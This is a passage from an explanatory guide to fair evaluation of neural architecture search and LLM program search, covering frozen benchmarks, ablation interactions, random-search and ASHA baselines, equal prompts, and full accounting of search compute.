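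Yang and colleagues then replaced the DARTS operations with a deliberately poor set: four plain convolutions of sizes from 1×1 to 11×11, two kinds of max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each patch), a skip connection and "none". They trained 56 random architectures from this space with the same recipe, and the distribution of accuracies shifted by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed layout of the cells matters more than the operations inside them. However, plain convolutions have more weights than the separable ones in DARTS, which may have partly compensated for the poorer operations.

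In wider search spaces, architecture can matter more than the recipe. Jeong and colleagues had a language model spend 160 evaluations tuning only the recipe of its first proposed architecture, and compared this with 160 evaluations in which it could also change the architecture. On Spherical, tuning the recipe cut the error from 77.32% to 68.41%, while changing both cut it to 45.08%. Changing both was far better on five of six tasks. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) covers a large set of experiments that AI agents ran on detecting vehicle collisions. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variance in the score, or 50% when each architecture had equal weight. These percentages depend heavily on how widely the agents varied each factor. The recipe is most likely to outweigh the architecture when all the candidates are similar, as they are in the DARTS space.

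### Freezing the benchmark

For someone comparing search methods, this leads to a short procedure:

1. Choose an existing NAS benchmark and record the exact version of its code.
2. Freeze everything that final training uses, including the number of cells and channels. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures at two different depths, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.54, and some architectures moved by as many as 18 places.
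3. Put every method and every baseline through that code. Retrain the baselines instead of copying their scores.
4. Change one component at a time, and keep a run of the unchanged version next to each change.
5. If the benchmark itself has to change, report the effect of that change as a separate result. With a new recipe, this means also running the old method under it.

Yang and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without training tricks. Lindauer and Hutter accept that there can be good reasons to change the recipe, but ask researchers to state the change prominently in the paper. Each search method also has its own hyperparameters, such as the length of the search, which aren't part of the benchmark.

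*QuaNAS* (2026), a NAS method that reuses data from earlier searches, is a good example of using a retrained baseline. The paper trains a reference model for each task with ten seeds, using the same recipe as for the network the search found. For images the reference was ResNet-18, and one of the datasets was shrunk to 32×32 pixels. That reference is not state of the art, but comparing against it shows what the search added under those conditions.

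Copying a baseline's score is risky even when it comes from the same collection of code. In one experiment in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote training recipes for 25 networks that gave different layers different learning rates, and the search judged each recipe against the accuracy stored for the original network. Retraining 19 of the originals later showed that the stored accuracies were 12.8 points too low for the four networks the search had selected as successes, which turned an apparent gain of 9.0 points into a loss of 3.9. For the 13 networks it had not selected, the gap was 1.4 points. A search that measures gains against stored scores will tend to pick networks whose stored scores are too low, so its best results are the most likely to be false.

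### Splitting a gain between two changes

An ablation removes or changes one component at a time to see how much it contributes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, also describes adding components to the baseline one by one and replacing a component with a simpler one. In NAS, the obvious replacement is to use random search instead of the search method and keep everything else the same.

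Removing a component and adding it can give different answers, because components interact. Suppose that a paper introduces a new search method together with a new recipe, and reports an accuracy of 98.2% where the old method with the old recipe had 96.8%. To find out where the 1.4 points came from, the researchers need all four combinations. The numbers here are invented:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
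|---|---|---|
| Old search method | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| New search method | 97.0% | 98.2% |

Adding the new method to the old training recipe gains 0.2 points, while removing it from the new recipe loses 0.6. Both results are correct, but a paper that ran only the second ablation could make the method look three times as useful as a paper that ran only the first. The new recipe adds 0.8 points with the old method and 1.2 with the new one.

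The difference between the two answers is the interaction. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, gives the standard formula. With the method as the first index, the recipe as the second, and 1 for new and 0 for old, it is

$$\Delta = M_{11} - M_{10} - M_{01} + M_{00}$$

which here comes to 98.2 − 97.0 − 97.6 + 96.8 = 0.4 points. So the gain of 1.4 splits into 0.2 from the method alone, 0.8 from the recipe alone and 0.4 that appears only when they are together. Alternatively, one can share the interaction equally, which gives the method 0.4 and the recipe 1.0. Neither split is the true one, so it is best to print the whole table. A reader who plans to keep the old recipe needs the 0.2.

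Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences. If each cell is the average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, its standard error is 0.2/√5, or about 0.09. The standard error is about 0.13 for a difference between two cells and about 0.18 for the interaction, which combines four. An interaction of 0.4 points would then be just over two standard errors from zero.

Jeong and colleagues ran three of the four cells. They took the networks that AgentNAS had found and retrained them with the recipe of einspace, an earlier NAS method. These are the test errors on Spherical:

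| | einspace recipe | AgentNAS recipe |
|---|---|---|
| einspace network | 66.37% | not run |
| AgentNAS network | 58.83% | 38.71% |

Of the 27.7-point improvement, the network accounts for 7.5 under the einspace recipe. The other 20.1 came with the AgentNAS recipe, and without the fourth cell nobody can tell whether that recipe would have helped the einspace network just as much. The 38.71% is also a lucky run, as the average over ten seeds was 45.21%. Jeong and colleagues concluded that the architecture alone accounts for much of the gain over einspace. That conclusion fits CIFARTile, a task built from tiled photographs, better than Spherical, because the network accounts for 19.3 of the 28.8 points on CIFARTile. On Darcy Flow, a fluid simulation task, the winner depended on the recipe. The AgentNAS network had a slightly higher error than einspace under the einspace recipe (0.017 against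 0.014) but a much lower one (0.006) under its own, which trains for 1,000 epochs instead of 200.

Each added on/off component doubles the number of combinations, so three components give eight and four give 16. The CONCORD-Rec developers trained all eight combinations of three components, then tested a fourth component only on the best and most informative of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a more systematic shortcut to test four add-ons for a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator. It ran eight of the 16 combinations, those with an even number of add-ons, and then added one combination of three that looked promising.

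Each add-on is present in four of the eight cells and absent from the other four, so its average effect is the difference between two averages. Scores averaged 0.880 with a search tool for the simulator's documentation and 0.917 without it, so the tool lowered the score by 0.037, the largest effect of the four. Ho and colleagues could estimate the separate effects cleanly, but the design mixes up the interaction between any two add-ons with the interaction between the other two. If a pair had worked especially well together, they could not have told from the eight cells which pair it was.

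### What still differs when the code is the same

Two groups can run the same NAS benchmark and still get results that aren't comparable. Lindauer and Hutter name three common causes: differences in hardware, deep learning library versions, and method run times. If method A took twice as long as method B, but on an older GPU, the GPU may explain the entire difference.

Hardware can also affect which architecture performs best. In the AgentNAS experiments, each candidate trained for at most one hour on a GPU with 11 GB of memory. Only 1.5% of about 4,500 architectures ran out of memory, but 37.6% of the successful trial runs used at least 95% of the hour. On a faster GPU, some slower architectures would probably have done better. One baseline, WideResNet-16-4, didn't fit on the GPU for Darcy Flow, so Jeong and colleagues had to use its published score.

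The best control is to run everything on the same type of machine with the same library versions. Lindauer and Hutter suggest packing the software into a container, which fixes the versions, and running all the methods from one shared library of NAS code. The QuaNAS developers trained every model on a single GPU and measured each one's speed on one thread of the same processor, taking the median of 200 runs after 50 warm-up runs. If one machine isn't enough, spreading each method's runs evenly over several helps ensure that no method gets only the fast ones. Limiting training by epochs instead of minutes also makes accuracy depend less on the hardware, although the training time still needs reporting.

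Some differences will remain, and papers should disclose them. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) ticks the box for confounding factors in the NAS checklist, but adds that running parts of the search on GPUs and parts on CPUs left "a subtle bias" in the results. This explanation is more useful than a tick alone, though an estimate of the bias's size would have been better still.

### When a shared recipe favours one side

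A training recipe is always tuned with particular networks in mind, so fixing it can favour architectures that resemble them. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) gives an example on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, using the best recipe found for each.

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
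| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

Each network scores higher than the other under its own recipe. The interaction between network and recipe is 80.4 − 79.6 − 79.2 + 79.9 = 1.5 points, which is larger than the gap between the networks under either recipe. Two papers that followed every other rule but fixed different recipes would have reached opposite conclusions about which network is better.

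The same can happen with similar networks. *FBNetV3* (Dai, Wan and colleagues, 2020) compared a wider and a deeper version of ResNet-18. The wider one led by 70.8% to 70.7% under one recipe and trailed by 73.3% to 73.8% under another. A lead of 0.1 points could easily be noise, so this is weaker evidence of a reversal, but their relative accuracy did change with the recipe.

The recipe also needs to be reasonably good before it is fixed, because it can be a bad choice for every method in the comparison. In the study by Vysyaraju and colleagues, one schedule of layerwise learning rates left ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, 3.3 points below its control at a base learning rate of 0.01 and 17.6 points above it at 0.1. In longer runs of 100 epochs, the schedule beat an untuned control by 3.4 points and lost to a tuned one by 2.4. Anyone who fixed an untuned recipe could therefore have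 reported a large gain from a method that does harm in a well-tuned setup.

The objection is weaker for comparisons of search methods within one narrow space, because the candidates are alike and every method can take the recipe into account as it searches. It is much stronger when the space contains very different kinds of network, or when the comparison includes hand-designed networks with their own recipes.

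Repeating the final training under a second recipe takes relatively little computation and checks whether the ranking of the methods depends on the recipe. If the ranking holds, the conclusion is safer, and if it changes, readers should know. Tuning the recipe separately for each method with equal effort, as Wen and colleagues did for optimisers, is more thorough. However, it takes far more computation, and the result then describes the method and its tuning together.

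Another option is to make the recipe part of the search space for every method in the comparison. Dai and colleagues searched 10^17 architectures together with 10^7 recipes, which was feasible because a model predicted the accuracy of most combinations. AgentNAS does this on a smaller scale by letting the search multiply the learning rate by a factor between 0.25 and 4. The search changed the learning rate on nine of 17 tasks, which suggests that a learning rate tuned for one network often isn't the best for closely related networks.

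Some evidence also favours sharing a recipe. Dai and colleagues tuned one for a single network, which gained 0.8 points, and then applied it unchanged to other common networks, which gained up to 5.7. Good recipes therefore carry over to some extent. But Vysyaraju and colleagues ranked 38 learning-rate strategies by their effect on each of a set of architectures, and the rankings for pairs of architectures had an average correlation of only 0.46. For a paper about a search method, a frozen benchmark with a second recipe as a check is a sensible compromise. Someone choosing a network to deploy should tune each finalist separately, because the network only has to perform well with its own recipe.

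## Choose baselines that could win

Once researchers have frozen the benchmark, they have to decide what to run on it besides their own method. The comparison is only informative if the other methods had a realistic chance of winning. Three baselines help to show where a good result came from:

| Baseline | What it does | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Returns one architecture drawn at random | Searching beats not searching |
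| Random search | Evaluates random architectures for as long as the new method runs and keeps the best | The search method chooses candidates better than chance |
| Tuned general-purpose optimiser | Treats the architecture as a list of ordinary hyperparameters and optimises those | The parts built specially for NAS are worth having |

Random sampling takes no search time, and its expected score is the average over the whole search space. It therefore measures how good the space and the training recipe are without any search. A single draw is noisy, so researchers should train several architectures and report the average. In the DARTS space, where accuracies on CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of 0.23 points, an average over eight random architectures has a standard error of about 0.08 points.

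Lindauer and Hutter advise running random search for the same time as the new method and scoring its candidates in the same way. If the new method uses weight sharing while random search trains every candidate separately, a win could come from faster scoring rather than a better choice of candidates. Li and Talwalkar could separate the two because they ran random search both with weight sharing and with separate training and early stopping. On CIFAR-10, DARTS led the early-stopping version by 0.27 points but the weight-sharing version by only 0.09.

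Early NAS papers neglected general-purpose optimisers more than any other baseline. NAS is a special case of hyperparameter optimisation, because the operation at each place in a cell is a setting chosen before training. Yet in 2019 Li and Talwalkar knew of no tests of leading general-purpose optimisers on the standard NAS benchmarks.

A hand-designed network is worth including as a baseline when a paper recommends the architecture itself. The best cell that Li and Talwalkar found on Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 55.5, but an LSTM with a more elaborate output layer had already reached 54.4. They thought their cell would also improve with that layer, but left the layer out to keep the comparison with DARTS and ENAS fair.

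### The arithmetic of a weak baseline

Random search can lose simply because it drew too few architectures. Suppose that a good result means an architecture in the top 1% of the search space. One draw misses the top 1% with probability 0.99, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $0.99^n$. The chance that at least one draw hits it is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

| Random baseline | Architectures | Chance of including a top-1% architecture |
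|---|---|---|
| ENAS paper | 1 | 1% |
| DARTS paper, Penn Treebank | 8 | 8% |
| DARTS paper, CIFAR-10 | 24 | 21% |
| Re-test of 2019, Penn Treebank | over 300 | 95% |
| Re-test of 2019, CIFAR-10 | over 700 | 99.9% |

The ENAS paper's baseline was really random sampling. The DARTS paper's eight random draws had a 92% chance of including no architecture from the top 1%, so even a mediocre search method would often have beaten them. The last two rows of the table show Li and Talwalkar's random search with early stopping.

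The number of draws random search needs to hit a given top percentage of architectures doesn't depend on the size of the search space. Three hundred draws are as likely to hit the top 1% of 10^18 architectures as the top 1% of 10,000. Researchers can therefore decide in advance how many architectures to sample for the baseline. For a 95% chance of success, random search needs 59 draws to hit the top 5%, 299 for the top 1% and about 3,000 for the top 0.1%.

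The formula gives an upper limit on how often random search succeeds, because the scores used to choose among architectures are noisy and the search may draw a good one but fail to select it. The top 1% may also be a modest target. In a space of 423,624 architectures, such as NASBench-101, it contains more than 4,000. Three hundred draws have only a 3% chance of hitting the top 0.01%, so that is where a better search method has the most room to improve on random search.

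### Early stopping with ASHA

Training 300 architectures in full on Penn Treebank would have taken about 150 GPU days, at half a GPU day each. Li and Talwalkar did their whole search in two, using ASHA (Asynchronous Successive Halving Algorithm), which Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*. It draws candidates at random, like ordinary random search, but gives most of the training time to those that start well. With Li and Talwalkar's settings, it works like this:

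1. Draw architectures at random and train each for one epoch.
2. Promote the best quarter, judged on validation data, to four times as much training, which is four epochs.
3. Promote the best quarter of those to 16 epochs, then repeat at 64 and 256. The limit of 300 epochs leaves no room for another round.
4. Return the architecture with the best score.

Starting with 256 architectures gives the following costs:

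| Epochs each | Architectures | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 |
| 4 | 64 | 256 |
| 16 | 16 | 256 |
| 64 | 4 | 256 |
| 256 | 1 | 256 |

The total is 1,280 epochs, or 1,024 if the program resumes training from saved networks instead of restarting. Ordinary random search could fully train only five architectures in 1,280 epochs. Five draws have a 5% chance of including a top-1% architecture, compared with 92% for 256 draws.

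In plain successive halving, every architecture in a round must finish before any can move up, so one slow architecture holds up the rest. ASHA is asynchronous, meaning that it does not wait for the round to finish. When a GPU becomes free, ASHA looks for an architecture that is in the top quarter of its round so far and has not yet moved up. If there is none, it starts a new random one. This promotes some architectures too early, because better ones may still arrive. Li and colleagues estimate that the number of wrong promotions in the first round is roughly the square root of the number of candidates, or about 16 for 256 candidates.

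ASHA's developers also compared it with BOHB, an optimiser that stops poor candidates early but uses a model of earlier results to propose new ones. On the DARTS space for CIFAR-10, with 16 machines and four trials per method, ASHA's architectures had an average error of 3.24%, BOHB's 3.36% and those of plain successive halving 3.42%. These gaps are small, the developers were testing their own method, and their version of BOHB waited for whole rounds to finish. On a single machine, the methods performed about equally on two other CIFAR-10 tasks. ASHA's random proposals may therefore not be better than BOHB's model-based ones, but ASHA is a serious competitor for a new NAS method.

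ASHA's weakness is that some architectures learn slowly but finish well. Li and Talwalkar trained four cells from different searches on Penn Treebank. After 300 epochs the cells were nearly tied, with validation perplexities between 63.8 and 64.0, but after 3,600 epochs their test perplexities ranged from 55.5 to 56.5. We learn much less from one epoch than from 300, so ASHA surely discards some good architectures in its first round.

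*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) hedges against this by running successive halving several times, varying the number of candidates and how long each is first trained. With a maximum of 81 epochs, one run starts 81 candidates at one epoch each, another starts 27 at three epochs, and the most cautious trains five candidates for all 81. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, an intermediate run did best, and Hyperband came close to it. Hyperband is the safer baseline when nobody knows how early good candidates stand out.

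### Multiples of random search

An accuracy gain of 0.2 points can be impressive in one search space and trivial in another. It is easier to compare results across search spaces by reporting how many times as much computation random search would need to reach the same result. The Hyperband paper reports its speedups this way. It also includes "random 2×", a random search with twice the budget of the other methods.

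One study tuned an image network on three datasets, with ten runs per method and enough budget to train 50 settings in full. Only Hyperband and a version of the optimiser SMAC with early stopping consistently beat random search with a doubled budget, although several of the other optimisers were far more sophisticated than random search. Those optimisers did not use early stopping. Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, and SMAC with early stopping was at most seven times as fast.

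The multiple can also reveal an inefficient method. Suppose a new method evaluates 100 architectures and finds one in the top 0.1% half the time. Random search needs 693 draws for the same chance, so the multiple is 693/100, or about seven. If the method finds only a top-1% architecture half the time, random search needs 69 draws and the multiple is about 0.7. The method is then less efficient than random search, even though finding a top-1% architecture in 100 evaluations may sound good.

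A method's speedup over random search depends on the target and on the kind of random search. A method that is ten times as fast as random search with full training may be no faster than ASHA, a form of random search with early stopping. Li and Talwalkar therefore suggest random search with early stopping as the reference for NAS. Random search also runs easily on many machines at once, so someone considering a complicated method that is 1.5 times as fast could instead rent 50% more GPUs for random search.

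### Baselines for LLM program search

The same comparisons apply when a language model writes the candidates, but researchers often omit them. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites Yang and Shi's audit of 27 recommendation and ranking systems that revise their own configuration or code. None of the evaluations included a random search with an equal budget.

Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple baselines on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In each problem, a program must output a list of numbers, which a checker scores. In circle packing, for example, the numbers specify how to place 26 circles in a square without overlap, and the score is the sum of the radii. Because AlphaEvolve is not public, Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that, like AlphaEvolve, keeps an archive of programs and asks a model to improve them.

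Gideoni and colleagues' simplest baseline gives a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. They call this random sampling, but it evaluates many candidates, so it is closer to random search, and "independent sampling" is a clearer name. Their other baseline, sequential sampling, generates 20 programs at a time. The prompt for each new batch includes three programs from the previous one, chosen at random, regardless of score, from those that ran without errors. The process restarts after ten batches.

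Each method had 20 dollars per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. An arrow shows whether higher or lower is better.

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8892 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
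| Erdős' minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1447 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

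Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The count of four makes independent sampling look better than it was. Two of the four were ties among all three methods, and the two wins came on sums and differences of sets and on the kissing number, where all three methods fell well short of the earlier record. On the second autocorrelation inequality, ShinkaEvolve was clearly ahead and was the only method to beat the record. The case for sequential sampling is stronger, since it was the only method to beat the record on Heilbronn triangles.

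Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than 70 dollars each time. The average ranks were 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve, 1.8 for sequential sampling and 2.3 for independent sampling, so the evidence supports calling the sampling baselines competitive with ShinkaEvolve, but not better. They seem to have treated ShinkaEvolve fairly, since they tuned some of its settings after it did worse with the defaults, and one of its developers helped with the runs.

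The right simple baseline depends on the task. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for data-science competitions, on only two of ten competitions from the website Kaggle, while sequential sampling did so on six. Programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues had to give both baselines a debugging step.

Xu and colleagues found a larger benefit from feedback. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 600,000 tokens for each of 40 programming-contest problems. Independent sampling scored 1,426 points and their version of ShinkaEvolve scored 1,402, so comparing only those two would have suggested that search adds nothing. But a third method scored 1,560. In this method, the model wrote a program, revised it up to five times using its test results, and then started afresh. This suggests that revising programs helped but ShinkaEvolve's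 archive of earlier programs did not. On ten newer contests, however, independent sampling scored slightly higher than the third method (75.2 against 73.2 on a different scale), a gap well within the noise.

Strong baselines are useful for developers too. In *ExpEvolve*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looks for the ideas separating good programs from bad ones, comparing it mainly with sequential sampling, a baseline that can win. With 200 programs per run on 11 mathematical tasks, their system beat both sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve in most settings. It reached some results with a fifth of the budget, though that is the best case.

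General-purpose optimisers are also still hard to beat. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares four classical optimisers, four that rely on language models and one hybrid. Each had 24 hours of GPU time and three seeds to improve a model's training. The classical optimisers won within a fixed search space. A language model that could edit the code directly came closer but still lost to the best of them. The purely LLM-based methods did not come out ahead even when leading models from early 2026 replaced the open model. The study covers one task with three seeds, and language models have improved since.

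### The same information for every method

A baseline can also lose because its prompt contains less information. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and advice such as placing larger circles near the centre. The system found its published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt that just described the task. Six runs are weak evidence, because if the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded regardless, all three runs with the default prompt would be among those four one time in five. But the risk is obvious enough that Gideoni and colleagues gave every method the minimal prompt in their main comparison.

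Giving the baselines the expert prompt would not have been fair either. With it, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers aimed it at ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which other methods may not make. A sensible design is to run every method with the minimal prompt first, then spend equal effort on a prompt for each method and publish all the prompts.

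A method's starting point can also give it an advantage. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examines a language model that seemed to find good hyperparameters for tabular data in very few trials, but had started from a good default configuration. When classical search started from the same configuration, it matched the language model within a few evaluations and then did better. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 points in cross-validation and nothing measurable on held-out data. The Hyperband developers instead switched off the feature that gave rival optimisers promising starting points. Giving every method the same good starting point is usually better, because people tuning models in practice do start from a good default.

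### Easy search spaces and useless searches

A strong random baseline often shows only that the search space is easy. If nearly every architecture is good, no method can stand out. Lindauer and Hutter noted in 2020 that random search often came within 0.5% of the optimum on existing benchmarks, and asked for harder ones.

The uncertainty inequality shows how a search space can limit the results of every method. The task is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. The original formulation allowed only sums of four terms, and all three of Gideoni and colleagues' methods found 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same 20 dollars. Search within the old formulation had improved the record by 0.0002, and the new formulation improved it by another 0.0039, about 20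 times as much. Shrinking a search space has the opposite effect. When they limited the radius of the circles to 0.1, every method stopped at 2.514.

To tell an easy space from a useless search, researchers need to know how good the best architectures are and how far the baselines fall short:

| Random sampling | Random search | New method | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the best | Near the best | Near the best | The space is too easy to separate methods |
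| Far from the best | Near the best | Near the best | The budget is large enough for chance to succeed |
| Far from the best | Far from the best | No better than random search | The search adds nothing here |
| Far from the best | Far from the best | Clearly better than random search | The search works |

In the DARTS space on CIFAR-10, the best of 214 random architectures was only half a point above the average, so a search has little room to improve on a random choice. On NASBench-101, the best architecture was four points above the average, but ENAS usually lost to ten random draws, so its search added nothing.

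*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares a guided search that builds programs from typed parts with random draws from the same space under the same rules. The median program from the guided search was 65.6% accurate, and the median random program was 17.5% accurate. Medians are more convincing here than the best program from each group, which could be a lucky draw. It is also informative to compare how methods improve over the course of a search. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a language model wrote programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among users. Each method had 64 proposals and ten runs. Prompting alone gained little after the first draws, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving.

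If the space does turn out to be easy, the search method may still be useful, but the researchers have no evidence that it helps and should test it on a harder space or with a smaller budget. In any case, one budget may not be enough. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three LLM search strategies on five tasks with many combinations of seeds and iterations, and the ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one seed was the best with forty.

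## Give every method the same budget and count all of it

Even a good baseline loses if it gets too little computation. This usually happens by accident. Researchers take a search time from an earlier paper and give every method that much, without noticing that the figure covers only part of the computation the original method used. Papers often report the time for one search when the developers ran several and kept the best, and they leave out the training used to choose it. They rarely count the time spent tuning the search method. Some also list times measured on different GPUs in the same table column.

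### What a search costs from start to finish

In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter give a formula for the whole cost. Suppose that a method runs $k$ searches that take $T_{search}$ each, and then trains each of the $k$ resulting architectures for $T_{valid}$ to choose the best one. The cost to report is

$$k \times (T_{search} + T_{valid})$$

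If a user needs a trained network as well as a design, the total also includes $T_{final}$, the time for the final training. Running the searches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't change the total compute time.

Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS on CIFAR-10 with four searches of one GPU day each. They then trained the architecture selected by each search for 600 epochs, which took 1.5 GPU days per architecture. The total was therefore 4 × (1 + 1.5) = 10 GPU days, whereas counting only one search would give 1 GPU day.

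| Method on CIFAR-10 | Searches | GPU days per search | GPU days to validate each winner | Total GPU days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 5 |
| DARTS, rerun | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| ENAS, run by the DARTS developers | 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 4 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 8.7 |

ENAS was reported to take half a GPU day, but it took 6 GPU days when the DARTS developers chose its cell the same way they chose their own. The formula can also be used to check a paper's arithmetic. Li and Talwalkar report a total of 9.7 GPU days for random search with weight sharing, but its two phases are listed as 2.7 and 6, which add up to 8.7, so one of the three numbers is probably a misprint.

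If a method's compute is understated, a baseline given the same budget will be too weak. Random search with early stopping took about 19 minutes per architecture on this task, so it can evaluate about 76 architectures in one GPU day and about 760 in ten. The chance of drawing at least one architecture from the top 1% is 53% with 76 draws and more than 99.9% with 760. Matching the baseline to the compute of one DARTS search would make DARTS look better than it is.

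The validation phase matters most when the search is fast. The evolutionary search behind AmoebaNet trained more than 27,000 models for 50 epochs each, then trained 100 models for 600 epochs to choose among them. *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (2017) puts the search at 60.8 billion training examples and validation at 2.7 billion, or 4% of the total. In the DARTS rerun, validation took 60% of the total. Leaving out validation therefore slightly understates the compute used by a slow search but omits most of the compute used by a weight-sharing one.

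Adding the final training brings the DARTS rerun to 11.5 GPU days. This may count some work twice, because Li and Talwalkar had already trained the finalists for the full 600 epochs and could have kept the winner's weights. But a method that holds back images for validation may still need to retrain on all the images. The ten final training runs behind the reported average error took another 15 GPU days, but those runs were for measuring the result, and someone using the method would need only one.

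### Work done before the search starts

*Neural Architecture Transfer* (2020) divides the computation in NAS into work done before, during and after the search. Its own method trains a supernet, the large network that supplies the shared weights, for 1,200 hours before the search begins, so a table of search times would leave out most of the computation.

Tuning time is even easier to overlook. Lindauer and Hutter point out that for DARTS, the search method's own hyperparameters can determine whether it finds excellent or very poor architectures. They argue that if a new dataset requires new settings, the time spent finding them is part of the method's runtime. Otherwise researchers have only switched from designing architectures by hand to tuning the search method by hand.

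Li and Talwalkar listed the settings they tried, so we can estimate how much compute the tuning used. On CIFAR-10 they tried five settings of random search with weight sharing, ran four searches with each, and trained every winner for 600 epochs. Validation alone took 6 GPU days per setting, or about 24 GPU days for the four settings they rejected. The reported total of 8.7 GPU days covers only the fifth setting, and including the tuning raises it to more than 32. Comparing that figure with the 10 GPU days for DARTS would be unfair, because nobody knows how much tuning the DARTS settings needed. When only one side has disclosed its tuning, the best option is to compare the two methods without tuning and report the known tuning compute separately.

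Lindauer and Hutter dismiss statements like "We slightly tuned the hyperparameters" as too vague to help anyone. A useful description gives the final settings, the alternatives tried, the dataset and score used to choose between them, and the total GPU time. The checklist for *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022) reports no tuning, which is clear, but readers also need to know where the settings came from. It also reports that most experiments used the same training procedure for the search and the final evaluation, so the evaluation took no extra time, and that retraining the DARTS architecture on CIFAR-10 took about 1.5 GPU days.

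Several searches can sometimes share the same preparation. A supernet used for five datasets adds 240 hours of preparation per dataset, which equals the 10 GPU days of the DARTS rerun if the hardware is comparable, and a sixth dataset would lower that figure. Tuning compute is one-off only if the settings carry over to new datasets. Developers should therefore report one-off and recurring compute separately, so that users can divide the one-off part by their number of tasks.

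A recent example is Xu and colleagues' AIDE², in which a stronger language model spent 85 rounds, over about eight days, rewriting an agent that solves programming contests. On ten contest problems, the original agent scored 1,536 and the rewritten one 1,790, each with a limit of five dollars per problem per run. That limit doesn't include the cost of the rewriting. Someone with thousands of similar problems could ignore that cost, but in a comparison on ten problems it could easily exceed the rest of the budget.

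### Units of compute

Even complete costs are hard to compare when papers measure them in different units.

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| GPU days | Works for every kind of NAS method | Depends on the GPU and the software |
| Epochs or training examples | Doesn't depend on the hardware | Large networks need more work per example |
| Floating-point operations | Doesn't depend on the hardware | Tracks running time only roughly |
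| Architectures or programs evaluated | Easy to count | One evaluation can cost much more than another |
| Tokens | Covers every call to a language model | Ignores the cost of running the candidates |
| Dollars | Can cover everything a user pays for | Prices change |

NAS papers usually report compute in GPU days. Li and Talwalkar ran experiments on two types of GPU and multiplied the time on the faster V100 by 1.5 to express it in P100 days. Without the conversion, an experiment of 9 P100 days would have looked like one of 6. A single factor is an approximation, because different networks gain different amounts from a newer GPU. They also didn't convert the figures they took from other papers.

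The unit can also be ambiguous when a job runs on several GPUs. The checklist for the grammar-based search spaces gives about 5 GPU days on eight GPUs for retraining on ImageNet. This could mean 5 GPU days in total, or five days on each of the eight GPUs, which would be 40 GPU days. Reporting the number of GPUs, the hours each one ran and the total GPU hours removes the ambiguity.

Counting evaluations works when every method trains its candidates separately and for about as long. Jeong and colleagues gave AgentNAS at most 320 evaluations, while einspace used 500 or 1,000. Weight-sharing methods train a single shared network, so their compute can't be counted in evaluations, and the paper also compared GPU hours and elapsed time. The 320 excludes the full training of the eight best candidates after each of AgentNAS's two search phases. An ordinary evaluation uses at most 30% of the epochs,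 so these sixteen full trainings are equivalent to at least 53 evaluations and bring the total to about 370. That is still below 500, but the comparison holds only if an einspace evaluation takes about as much compute as an AgentNAS one.

### Performance at every budget

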